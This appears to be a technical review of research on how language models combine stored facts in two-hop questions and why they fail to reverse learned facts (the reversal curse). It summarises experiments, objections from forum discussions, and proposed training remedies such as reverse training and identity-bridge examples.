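The correlation rests on only 12 tasks, because the researchers dropped any with fewer than 10 successes, but four other models gave similar results. The absence of a bridge is harder to interpret, because the logit lens would miss a bridge, such as a director, represented in a form that the model could not output as a word. The prompts may also have favoured the direct route, since they left the relations unstated, whereas Biran's prompts named both.

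A task's accuracy correlated only weakly with its bridge score ($r^2 = 0.22$), so accuracy depended little on the route. But the route matters for deductive closure. Suppose a model correctly says that the director of *Cape Fear* was born in 1942, the year of Martin Scorsese's birth. It then learns that someone else directed the film. Its answer would change if it had used the director, but it would still say 1942 if it had associated the film directly with that year. A correct answer to a joined question is therefore weak evidence that a model infers the consequences of its facts, since the answer might not depend on those facts.

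### Which facts the second step can reach

Several groups have trained small models from scratch on invented facts, so that they can control how each fact appears in training. Here, a fact is practised if the training data also uses it inside two-hop questions, and isolated if it appears only on its own.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained an eight-layer model on symbols that stood for entities and relations. The model first memorised its training data, then learned to join practised facts in new questions, and much later learned to join an isolated first fact to a practised second one. Like the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, it never learned to use an isolated fact as the second step.

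In a more precise test, the researchers removed selected facts from the second position in every training question but kept them in the first. The model then failed questions that needed those facts in the second position and did as well as before on the others. The results were the same when the training data also included each removed fact on its own.

Ye's team also found that early in training, when the model could answer only the two-hop questions it had memorised, the logit lens could already recover the bridge in 92% of cases that used practised facts. When the model began to generalise, its hidden states for the same bridge became more alike across different questions. A bridge that researchers can find in a hidden state may therefore still be in a form that later layers can't use. This could have happened in many of Biran's failures, where the bridge was present but the answer was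 wrong.

The two positions differ because training on a single fact also trains the first step of a two-hop question but not the second. No token in a transformer receives information from later words, so the model processes the start of a two-hop question exactly as it would process the single-fact question with the same opening words. In the second step, the entity is never written in the question and exists only as a hidden state.

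Zhang and colleagues worked out what the layers learn instead in another eight-layer model, trained on 40,000 facts, 5% of them isolated. When the model answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers found the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only turned it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers must then look up the second fact, which they never had to do for isolated facts during training.

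Two tests support this account. From layer 5 onwards, a linear map reproduced almost exactly what the upper layers did with single facts, but it did much worse on two-hop questions, where those layers have more to do. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, with no two-hop questions, and supplied the entity and relation as hidden states, as the second step receives them. Accuracy rose substantially on the two-hop questions the model had always got wrong.

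This extra training included no examples of joining facts, so it can't have taught the model to join them. It must have put the facts where the upper layers could use them. A standard transformer apparently needs a second copy of a fact in its higher layers before it can use that fact as a second step. Looped transformers don't need the second copy because they run the same layers twice.

### What kind of practice works

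These experiments use symbols far simpler than sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, pretraining text gave the model the practice it lacked at joining facts, but only for the people the text covered. The study added this material in nine ways, either in ordinary English or as bare triplets, and only some of the two-hop material named the bridge. The table shows the results for a small GPT-2 model in five of the nine conditions.

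| Material added in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, people in the added material | Two-hop accuracy, held-out people | Single-fact accuracy, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, bridge not named | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| English, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Triplets, bridge not named | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Triplets, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| English and triplets, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% | 82% |

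Text that named the bridge did not help on its own. This makes sense if the problem is where the model can look up the second fact. When the text names Zinedine's friend, the model can get the friend's birthday from the written name, which it could already do. Only text that leaves the friend unnamed requires the model to start the second lookup from a hidden state. The gain from such text could have a drawback, since triplets without the bridge left the model with only 40% of the held-out people's single facts.

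Fine-tuning the model on two-hop questions instead of adding material in pretraining raised accuracy to only 8% for the people the questions covered and left it at 1% for the held-out people.

The paper concludes that the added text probably taught the model associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts, which would mean the model lacks an inference step. But the results would be the same if the model had learned a reusable step that could access only facts it had practised using in that position, since it had not practised the held-out people's facts there.

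Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, separated these explanations, although only in a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations. Their training data included two-hop questions about the practised facts, which made up 95% of the total, but none about the isolated facts. They also repeated every fact, practised or isolated, with a meaningless placeholder in front, which shifted the fact along the input so that it lined up with the second step of a two-hop question.

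With the shifted copies, the model learned to combine the isolated facts perfectly, whereas its accuracy on them had stayed near zero without the copies. Two-hop questions about practised facts were therefore enough to teach the model to combine facts, once the isolated facts were available in the right form.

Removing parts of the data showed that the shifted copies were not sufficient alone:

- Without any two-hop questions, the model failed to combine even the practised facts.
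- With shifted copies of the isolated facts only, it failed on the isolated facts. It seems to need the practised facts in both formats to connect the shifted copies with what it learned from the two-hop questions.
- With shifted copies of only some isolated facts, it succeeded only partially, and in a larger version of the experiment it did not succeed at all.

A model can fail to combine two facts because it lacks the step, as the version without two-hop questions did, or because it has the step but can't apply it to certain facts, as happened with the isolated ones. The placeholder trick wouldn't work directly on a chatbot's training data, because ordinary text has no fixed positions to line facts up with. But the result shows that a standard transformer can combine facts it has never seen combined, without any change to its design.

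### Getting the bridge into the right form

The bridge also has to be in a form the second lookup can use. A model learns to produce "John Lennon" as an answer and to accept "John Lennon" as part of a question, but nothing in these small experiments forces the two to have the same representation. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes fixing this by adding training examples whose input and answer are the same entity. With these examples, models could answer two-hop questions they otherwise failed.

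*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a matching theorem that, in a simplified model, two-hop reasoning is impossible without such examples and perfect with them. The examples make the network represent the starting item and the bridge similarly. Its representation of "Imagine" would move closer to that of "John Lennon", and the model could then answer a question about the song as if it were about the man.

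This seems more like a shortcut than an inference, since the model never needs to work out the bridge. It seems to depend on the task being simple. When Venuto and Venuto tried the same examples in their more complex setting, without two-hop questions, the model did not learn to combine facts.

Ordinary language-model training creates a further problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that experiments like Ye's train the model to predict only the answer, whereas a real language model learns to predict every token. In "the mother of Ann's birthplace is", the model should be working out who Ann's mother is when it reaches "Ann's", but training teaches it to predict the next word, "birthplace", instead.

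Zhang and Chen trained models on two separate invented worlds but included two-hop sentences about only one. A standard eight-layer transformer correctly answered no more than 1.2% of the two-hop questions about the other world. They then built a model that converts its predicted bridge entity back into the vector for that entity's name and runs the same layers again. When trained only on answers, the best versions of this model scored almost 100%. When trained on every token, the most successful version averaged 78% at its peak, then declined because it got worse at the second step, although it could still recall both facts.

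Ordinary training eroded the model's ability to combine facts, although answer-only training succeeded with the same facts and architecture. This is the clearest case here of a model losing the use of a step while keeping the facts it needed. It suggests that the clean results of small experiments may not carry over to chatbots. Real text is much more varied than Zhang and Chen's fixed sentences, and it might erode the ability less or more.

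### A test in pretrained models

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* provides the best evidence that full-size pretrained models can carry out the second step. It also explains why models so often fail when the first step relies on a fine-tuned fact. For example, the new fact might be that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, and the question might ask for her country's head of state.

The paper first determines at which layers the second lookup uses the bridge. It takes an unmodified model's hidden state for "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and pastes it where the bridge should be. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this works in layers 2 to 10 but fails in late layers, as Biran's results would suggest. Across the models tested, pasting the state in early enough gives 60% to 90% of the accuracy that comes from naming the country in the question.

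Fine-tuning only slightly shifted the bridge in the middle layers towards the new country. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, where the second lookup finishes using the bridge, the hidden state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. The model had learned to output "Japan", but the second lookup still mostly used the old country. Between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers gave the new bridge itself, for example "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

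Replacing only the faulty bridge state raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Pasting in the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The replacement added no information about heads of state, so the model must already have known the second fact and been able to look it up. The new first fact was stored in a form that the second step could not use.

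Based on this diagnosis, the paper adds a term to the training objective that pulls the bridge towards the state the model has when it processes the new country's name. The term uses no two-hop examples, yet Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of two-hop questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 54% for the same chains with their original facts. Two other models improved in the same way. Some of the model's failures with its original facts may therefore also come from poorly formed bridges.

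Pasting the correct bridge state into models with no new facts did not close the gap. Accuracy reached 57% to 68%, although the models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. If the upper layers of a large model lack copies of some facts, as they did in Zhang's small model, a better bridge would not help the model use those facts. The experiment can't test this, because it changes only the first fact and leaves the second where pretraining stored it.

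## The reversal curse and what it shows

A model can miss a two-hop question by getting either the bridge entity or the second fact wrong. A reversed question has no bridge entity and needs only one fact, so it tests single-premise closure, and a failure has fewer possible explanations.

### What counts as the curse

Suppose a model learns only from sentences that put a name $n$ before a description $d$, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Neither Barrington nor her film exists. A tester then gives the model the description and asks for the name. Write $P(n \mid d)$ for the probability that the model gives to the right name, and $n_r$ for another name picked at random from the same training set. Berglund and colleagues say that the model suffers from the reversal curse when

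$$P(n \mid d) \le P(n_r \mid d).$$

A model can answer wrongly without showing the reversal curse. It might give "I don't know" a probability of 80%, but still give the correct name, Barrington, 5% and every other name 0.1%. Under the curse, the description does not make the correct name more likely relative to other names.

The random name has to come from the same training set as the correct one. In a supposed counterexample to the reversal curse, someone fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on made-up facts about Tom Cruise, and the model then named him when asked about those facts in reverse. The same method did not work for Uriah Hawthorne, an invented composer. Berglund and colleagues replied in the discussion under *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, the forum post announcing their paper, that the training may just have made "Tom Cruise" a likelier answer to any question. Comparing the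 correct name with others that had the same amount of training removes that effect.

### The experiments of 2023

In their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, and sorted the resulting facts into three groups of 30. The name always came first in one group, and the description always came first in another. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that a fact can be stated either way. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents and tested each one-order fact with ten new prompts.

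On facts taught description first, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. On facts taught name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0.0% of the time. The 50.0% is partly due to scoring, since a whole description is harder to match word for word than a name. The 0.0% is below chance, since picking a random name from a list of 30 would be right 3.3% of the time.

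To see whether training had made the right name any more likely, the researchers compared its log-probability with that of a random name. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million parameters upwards, with three training runs each. No run showed a statistically significant difference. The right name was slightly less likely than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, but these aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence because all the runs used the same 30 facts.

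Berglund and colleagues were looking for a setting in which models would reverse what they had learned. None of their attempts worked:

- Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did Llama-1 with 7 billion parameters, Meta's first model of that name. Changing the learning rate and batch size made no difference.
- Paraphrases had helped models generalise from facts in the team's earlier work, but here they helped only in the trained direction.
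- The 30 extra facts in both orders did not teach the models to reverse the others.
- A larger dataset of 40,000 documents raised the smallest GPT-3 to 99.9% on description-first facts and left it at 0.0% in reverse.
- The team also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short string of input vectors. Llama-1 then found the right name no likelier after its own description than after someone else's.

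One commenter objected that these results showed the limits of fine-tuning, because a few hundred sentences have to overcome what a strong model has already learned, that nobody has heard of Daphne Barrington. But Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found that they failed completely at the same kind of inverse search. Roger Grosse and others at Anthropic, in a study cited by Berglund and colleagues, estimated how much individual training examples influenced the outputs of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in the same order as the test prompt had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. Both results make it unlikely that the failure is specific to fine-tuning.

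The best-known figures come from a different experiment, about real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb, and it named 1,573 of the 2,000 (79%). When given each parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in 33% of cases. The 33% is a generous estimate because they asked each question ten times and accepted a single right answer.

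This experiment is weak evidence for the curse as defined above, since GPT-4 did better than chance and its training data is unknown. Berglund and colleagues suspect that web pages seldom put the parent first, which would explain the gap if models don't transfer what they learn from one order to the other. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 may have refused to discuss people who weren't famous, because OpenAI had trained it to protect people's privacy. To check, the researchers tested Llama-1 models without this training, and these were also much better at naming parents than children.

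That check doesn't address the objection that one name identifies a person less reliably than the other. A reader can safely assume that "Tom Cruise" means the actor, but several people may share his mother's name, and only one of them has a famous son. Berglund and colleagues later conceded that the Tom Cruise example was badly chosen, because his mother goes by more than one name.

In the remaining experiment, some Llama-1 models learned from instructions of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", and others from "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". One question was about a favourite childhood book, with the answer *Charlotte's Web*. Each dataset had 1,100 such pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, which left 100 pairs for the test. The models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the question came first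 in the instruction, and less than 7% of the time when the answer came first. The 7% is probably chance, since some learned answers would also suit a related question.

Word order was enough to make the difference, since the two instructions mean the same thing. A person who had memorised either would know what to say on seeing the question, without having to reverse any relation.

### Does "A is B" entail "B is A"?

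An early version of the paper's abstract called the curse "a basic failure of logical deduction". The later abstract drops the phrase, but the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists the curse under formal reasoning.

One reader immediately objected under the forum post that "the apple is red" doesn't imply "red is the apple", and others made the same point on the linguistics blog Language Log with "Socrates is a man". In these sentences, as in "Tereshkova is a cosmonaut", "is" doesn't express identity. A model that treated every "is" as an equals sign would make many mistakes.

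The objection is right about English, but it doesn't follow that such sentences have no consequences in the other direction. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, suggest treating "A is B" as shorthand for any relation $R$ between $a$ and $b$. The valid reversal then uses the converse relation $R^{-1}$, which holds between $b$ and $a$ whenever $R$ holds between $a$ and $b$:

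$$R(a,b) \;\vdash\; R^{-1}(b,a).$$

The converse of "is a parent of" is "is a child of". If $R$ is identity, then $R^{-1}$ is too, so one can swap the two sides of "is". The table applies the rule to four statements. The one about dogs comes from a benchmark used in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026).

| Statement | What it expresses | What follows in reverse | Is there only one right answer to the reversed question? |
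|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | Identity | The director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington | Yes |
| Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer | A family relation | Tom Cruise is a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Only if she had no other children |
| Dogs are a type of mammal | One class within another | Mammals include dogs | No |
| The apple is red | A property | One of the red things is the apple | No |

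The reversed inference can be valid without a unique answer, since even "the apple is red" gives a correct answer to "Name something red". Uniqueness does matter for scoring, as with the two-hop question about The Centurians' record label. The celebrity experiment had the same problem because its prompt asked GPT-4 to "name a child of" each parent. If GPT-4 named a celebrity's sister, the answer was true but was scored as wrong. Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times partly for this reason.

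In the experiment with invented people, the researchers intended each description to fit exactly one person. A Language Log commenter noted that "the" usually signals this, whereas "a" signals membership of a class. But a description with "the" can still be ambiguous. Early versions of the paper used the example "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", and another commenter pointed out that this is true only if one starts counting in 1949. If one starts in 1871, the ninth was Friedrich Ebert. This problem doesn't arise for Uriah Hawthorne, because the researchers invented him as the only composer of *Abyssal Melodies*.

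A subtler objection accepts that the inference is valid but suggests that a model may not be able to tell. If it can't distinguish the "is" of identity from other uses of the word, it may reasonably decline to reverse any of them. But when the prompt contained both the fact and three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3 reversed almost all of the invented facts, so it could interpret the sentences well enough. Berglund and colleagues also argued in the forum discussion that a model unsure whether a statement was reversible should still make the right name somewhat likelier, and this didn't happen.

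The phrase "logical failure" conflates two claims. The first, that models can't infer "B is A" from "A is B", is false, at least when the premise is in the prompt. The second is that the facts a model can produce from its weights are not closed under this inference. The experiment shows this for the invented people, since the premise is an identity and the models could produce it but not its reverse. Whether the models might still believe what they can't produce is a separate question.

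### A failure to learn from the pattern

Berglund and colleagues offer another reading, which doesn't depend on deduction. They call the curse a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the models have not learned a general lesson about how facts appear in text. People vary the order of their sentences. An article that begins "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may go on "As the first woman in space, Tereshkova later became...". Let $D$ be the distribution of text from which the training data comes. If the statement $n = d$ occurs in $D$, and $n'$ and $d'$ are a name and a description paired at random, then

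$$P_D(d = n) > P_D(d' = n').$$

When "A is B" appears in text, "B is A" is more common than a reversed statement that pairs B with the wrong A. A model trained only to predict text could improve its predictions by using this regularity, whether or not it understands identity. After learning "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", it should give a higher probability to "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne".

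The absence of reversed sentences from the training data can't justify the models' failure on the reversed questions. According to one reply in the forum discussion, if a model has seen "A is B" many times and never "B is A", the absence is evidence that people don't say "B is A". In the experiment, each fact came in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order, so a careful statistician might conclude that the order was fixed. That could justify a low probability for the whole reversed sentence, but the test supplied the description and asked only which name went with it. Even if sentences rarely begin with "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is", Hawthorne is still the best guess for how one of them ends.

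Another commenter doubted that reversal was worth learning. The commenter argued that for each relation that stays true when swapped, there is another, such as "A mothered B", that becomes false. A model would have to learn which is which, and few people ask who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund and colleagues answered that an association from B to A is useful even when the relation has a direction. If A mothered B, then sentences like "B knows A" and "B is related to A" become more likely, so B should make A more likely. They added that new or little-appreciated facts may appear in only one order, and that these facts would matter to a model doing scientific research. Nobody in the exchange showed how much the reversal curse hurts performance on ordinary tasks, and Berglund and colleagues doubted that it hurts much.

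The meta-learning reading fits the evidence better than the deductive one. It covers the instructions, where there is no relation to invert, and it explains why the fair comparison is with a random name. It is also compatible with the failure of closure, since a model that had learned this lesson would have come closer to closure without doing logic. *The Reversal Curse* only sketches why training doesn't teach the lesson. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggests that models store the two directions as separate entries.

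People also remember things better in one direction. Most recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and a Language Log commenter recalled a similar failure in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Lessons played to a sleeper teach him that the Nile is the longest river in Africa, but he can't say which river is the longest in Africa. Huxley meant this as a sign that the sleeper had learned words and not a fact. Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect in people as stark as the one in their models, which could not answer in reverse at all.

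The discussion also includes a case in which ChatGPT contradicted itself. A user asked for what work Ed Witten had won a Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, in 1990, and it replied that Witten had never won one. When asked who won the medal in 1990, it included Witten in the list. GPT-4, by contrast, replied that it lacked the information when it failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The Witten example is one user's anecdote, but it suggests that a failed reversal can make a model's answers inconsistent as well as incomplete.

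### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer is no longer a reliable test of the reversal curse. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, notes that newer models are likely to answer it correctly and suggests that this is related to the date of the study. Developers have since trained models on text that discusses the paper and states the fact in the order that was once rare, so a current model can answer correctly by recalling that text.

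Controlled tests avoid this problem by teaching the model facts in one order only. Jeon and colleagues did so in 2026 with three standard models, which predict text from left to right. The newest was Qwen3.5-4B, which Alibaba designed for reasoning. The table compares some of their results with those for GPT-3. T-REx is a collection of facts that link two entities by a named relation.

| Model | Facts taught | Accuracy in the trained direction | Accuracy in reverse |
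|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (2023 test) | Invented people, description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2026 test) | Parent to child | 89.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026 test) | Parent to child | 99.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2026 test) | T-REx | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2026 test) | T-REx | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026 test) | T-REx | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Across all their datasets, reverse accuracy for these three models ranged from 0% to 16%. Llama had the highest score, on the parent-to-child facts, but it may have learned some of the reversed facts in pretraining because that dataset derives from Berglund's work on celebrities. Jeon and colleagues conclude that models built for reasoning do not automatically escape the curse. However, their test limited every answer to 32 tokens, which left Qwen3.5 little room to reason. The test does show that, after three years of progress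 in other respects, small models had still not learned to give a reversed answer immediately.

In April 2026, Chaudhry and colleagues tested a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Berglund's invented celebrities. A model that has only seen an unfamiliar name at the start of a sentence may be less likely to produce it as an answer, so to make the test fairer, they also trained Gemini to output names from the list at random. Reversal remained hard even when they trained the model to write out its reasoning, although it then scored well above chance.

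Their work on the other benchmark, about dogs and mammals, separates two cases that are easy to confuse. Sometimes a model can reach a reversed fact by combining other facts it has learned, and sometimes it must get there from a single fact. Written reasoning helped much more in the first case. Only the second case tests reversal alone, just as a two-hop question tests composition only when there is no shortcut.

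The reversal curse appears milder for facts from ordinary text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with questions in both directions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asked for what came later in the source text, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question asked for what came earlier, in this case the band.

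Their questions were checked more carefully for unique answers than those in the celebrity experiment. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, for example, so they added the director's name to the question asking which film premiered there. They also searched the web for other correct answers. Checking that the two questions made a valid and non-trivial pair removed 31.5% of the facts at that stage, and searching for other answers to the reverse questions removed a further 13.1%, which suggests that natural facts often don't reverse cleanly.

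The researchers then looked only at facts that a model had demonstrably stored, meaning it could supply the missing item when shown the original passage up to that point. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. With written reasoning, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

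A gap of 9 points falls well short of the curse as Berglund and colleagues defined it. The likely reason is that these facts also appear outside Wikipedia, and many will have occurred in both orders in the training data, so a model can answer the reverse question without reversing anything. Berglund and colleagues had predicted that large and varied training sets would hide the problem in this way. Calderon's figures are therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-5 can reverse a fact that appeared in its training data in only one order. Answering that would require a controlled test like Jeon's.

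When Calderon and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice version of the test, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers draw the bolder conclusion that models store the association in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it in one. But a list of options that includes "Oasis" puts the name in the prompt. The model can then go from Oasis to the club, which is the direction it learned, and check whether the club matches the question. So we would expect even a model that had stored the fact in only one direction to do well on this version.

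## Why training in one direction does not teach the other

The most common explanation of the reversal curse is that a language model stores facts in one direction, much as a printed phone book makes it easy to find a number from a name but slow to do the reverse. On this account, the feed-forward networks in the model's layers act as a table of keys and values, so "Daphne Barrington" can retrieve her film even if the film cannot retrieve her name. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes these memories as one-way because reaching a value does not activate its key. Retrieving B from A is therefore a different computation from retrieving A from B, and a model can learn one without the other.

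Training determines which entries a model gets. A model that predicts text from left to right gives a sequence of $D$ tokens the probability

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_D)=\prod_{t=1}^{D} p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}),$$

and training raises these factors for the text in the dataset. If a sentence consists of a name $n$ followed by a description $d$, the product is $p(n)\,p(d\mid n)$. Probability theory allows the same quantity to be split the other way:

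$$p(n)\,p(d\mid n) = p(d)\,p(n\mid d).$$

Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" raises $p(n)$ and $p(d\mid n)$, where $n$ is the name and $d$ is the description. The reversed question depends on $p(n\mid d)$, which never appears in the training objective. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Factorization Curse* that $p(n)\,p(d\mid n)$ and $p(d)\,p(n\mid d)$ should be equal, but that a network trained on the first need not do well on the second. A sequence of $D$ tokens can be factorized in $D!$ orders, and left-to-right training covers only one of them.

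Training does raise $p(n)$, but it does the same for every other name in the dataset. Even so, the missing conditional follows from the trained ones by Bayes' rule:

$$p(n\mid d)=\frac{p(n)\,p(d\mid n)}{\sum_{n'}p(n')\,p(d\mid n')}.$$

In principle, one could find Barrington by running the model once for each name and choosing the name that makes the description most likely. A model that answers immediately does not carry out this search, so it cannot produce the reversed fact on request, even though the fact is implicit in what it has learned.

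### Learning the relation but not the order

A model might also fail at reversal because it doesn't know that "son" is the inverse of "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this explanation from the one about order. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. Most of the text gave each family relation in both directions, so the models could learn which relations are inverses. For other families, the text included only the statement that A is the father of B.

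The researchers then asked the models two kinds of question about these families. "Who is the son of A?" starts from A, as the training sentence did, but requires the inverse relation. "Who is the father of B?" asks for what the text stated, but starts from B. In the best conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions starting from A. They did far worse on those starting from B, even though these required no inference.

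The gap was just as large for symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no separate inverse to learn. It almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"). So these models could make the logical step, but only when the question began with the same term as a training sentence. The evidence comes from small models, artificial sentences and mostly single training runs, and the researchers did not test whether pretrained models show the same pattern.

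### A proof for a one-layer model

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a version of the directed look-up account for a simplified one-layer transformer. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance. In the paper's simulations, the curse also appeared with more layers, larger vocabularies and longer names.

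Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a similar result and then show how to escape it. Their model receives a person $s$ and a relation $r$, such as Alice and "husband", and scores every possible answer. They fix the attention so that both inputs count equally, which leaves a single table of weights $W$ to learn:

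$$\text{scores}(s,r)=\tfrac12 W z_s+\tfrac12 W z_r,$$

where $z_s$ and $z_r$ are the vectors for the person and the relation. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. After training on forward facts alone, the margin on a reversed question is exactly zero against every other name of the right kind. Asked for Bob's wife, the model gives all the wives the same score.

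This happens even though Ma's team set the vector for "wife" to be the exact negative of the vector for "husband", so that the model would not have to learn that the relations are inverses. As in Zhu's experiment, encoding the relation was not enough for the model to infer facts in the other direction.

To fix this, they add the identity-bridge examples that other researchers used for two-hop questions, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but adding them makes the margin on reversed questions positive.

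A toy version with one couple and no relation words shows why. Let the columns of a table stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower-left entry is the forward fact, from Alice to Bob, and the two diagonal entries come from the identity sentences. No training sentence sets $x$, the weight from Bob to Alice. But gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when the rows are similar. Here the norm is $\sqrt{3+x^2+2|1-x|}$, which is about 2.24 when $x=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 when $x=1$. The table with the smallest norm that fits the three known entries therefore also contains the reverse fact. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal entries can be zero, and the norm is then $1+|x|$, which is smallest when $x=0$.

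With $x=1$, the toy table no longer distinguishes Alice from Bob. In the full model, the relation word has to determine which of them is the answer, so one would expect a real model to make mistakes like "The wife of Bob is Bob". Ma and colleagues found such mistakes when they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100 invented couples. When they added plain identity sentences, the model never learned the reversed facts and made this kind of mistake about 60% of the time.

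Rewording the sentences as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeating each forward fact six times raised reverse accuracy from about 0% to nearly 50%. Accuracy was much lower for longer names, falling from almost 100% when single-token numbers were used as names to 10% for names of three tokens.

The claim that the reworded sentences contain no reversed facts is debatable. If the model already represents "Alice's husband" as Bob, then "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" in effect trains it to go from Bob to Alice. Ma and colleagues instead argue that the model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and generalises that they also have the same wife. On either explanation, someone must write a new sentence for each couple.

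### What the remedies supply

Other remedies supply the missing training signal more directly. The table compares reverse accuracy after ordinary left-to-right training with accuracy after each remedy. The tests differ in difficulty, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Remedy | What it adds to training | Test | Reverse accuracy without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse training (Llama 2 7B) | A second copy of each text, with its parts in reverse order | Invented people, name first | 0% | 99% |
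| Blank infilling (GLM-2B) | Filling gaps using the text on both sides | Invented people, name first | 0% | 88% |
| BICO (Llama 7B) | Filling gaps, adapted to a left-to-right model | Invented people, name first | 0% | 68% |
| Masking at varying rates | Predicting any part of a text from any other part | Invented biographies, from birth date to name | 0% | 68% |
| Masked diffusion (one layer) | Filling gaps, also used to generate text | Pairs of symbols | 0% | 43% |
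| Identity bridge (Llama 3.2 1B) | Sentences that lead from a person back to the same person | Invented couples | About 0% | About 50% |

Reverse training is the most literal remedy. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Reversing the word order turns "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" into "Melodies Abyssal composed Hawthorne Uriah", so the model practises producing a scrambled name. On an artificial task, this method reached 95.8% accuracy when names had two words and 2.0% when they had five. Reversing the text but keeping each name in its normal order gave 100% at both lengths.

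Descriptions also have to stay intact when the training text is reversed. On facts taught description first, reversing everything except the names raised the 7-billion-parameter model's reverse accuracy only from 4% to 6%. Cutting the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversing the order of the chunks instead raised it to 70%.

The gains were much smaller when Golovneva's team used the method for pretraining. They compared two models with 1.4 billion parameters. One was trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and the other was trained on half as much text in both directions. The ordinary model named the famous child of a given parent within ten attempts in 3.9% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the reverse-trained model. The reverse-trained model had a slightly lower average on standard benchmarks, at 47.6% against 49.4%.

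Swapping names can also teach the model something false, such as "*Abyssal Melodies* composed Uriah Hawthorne" read as ordinary English. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three items, in which a model that treated every relation as symmetric would confuse the item before with the item after. When they swapped items without marking the reversed text, 44% of the answers had this error, but accuracy was 100% when they marked it.

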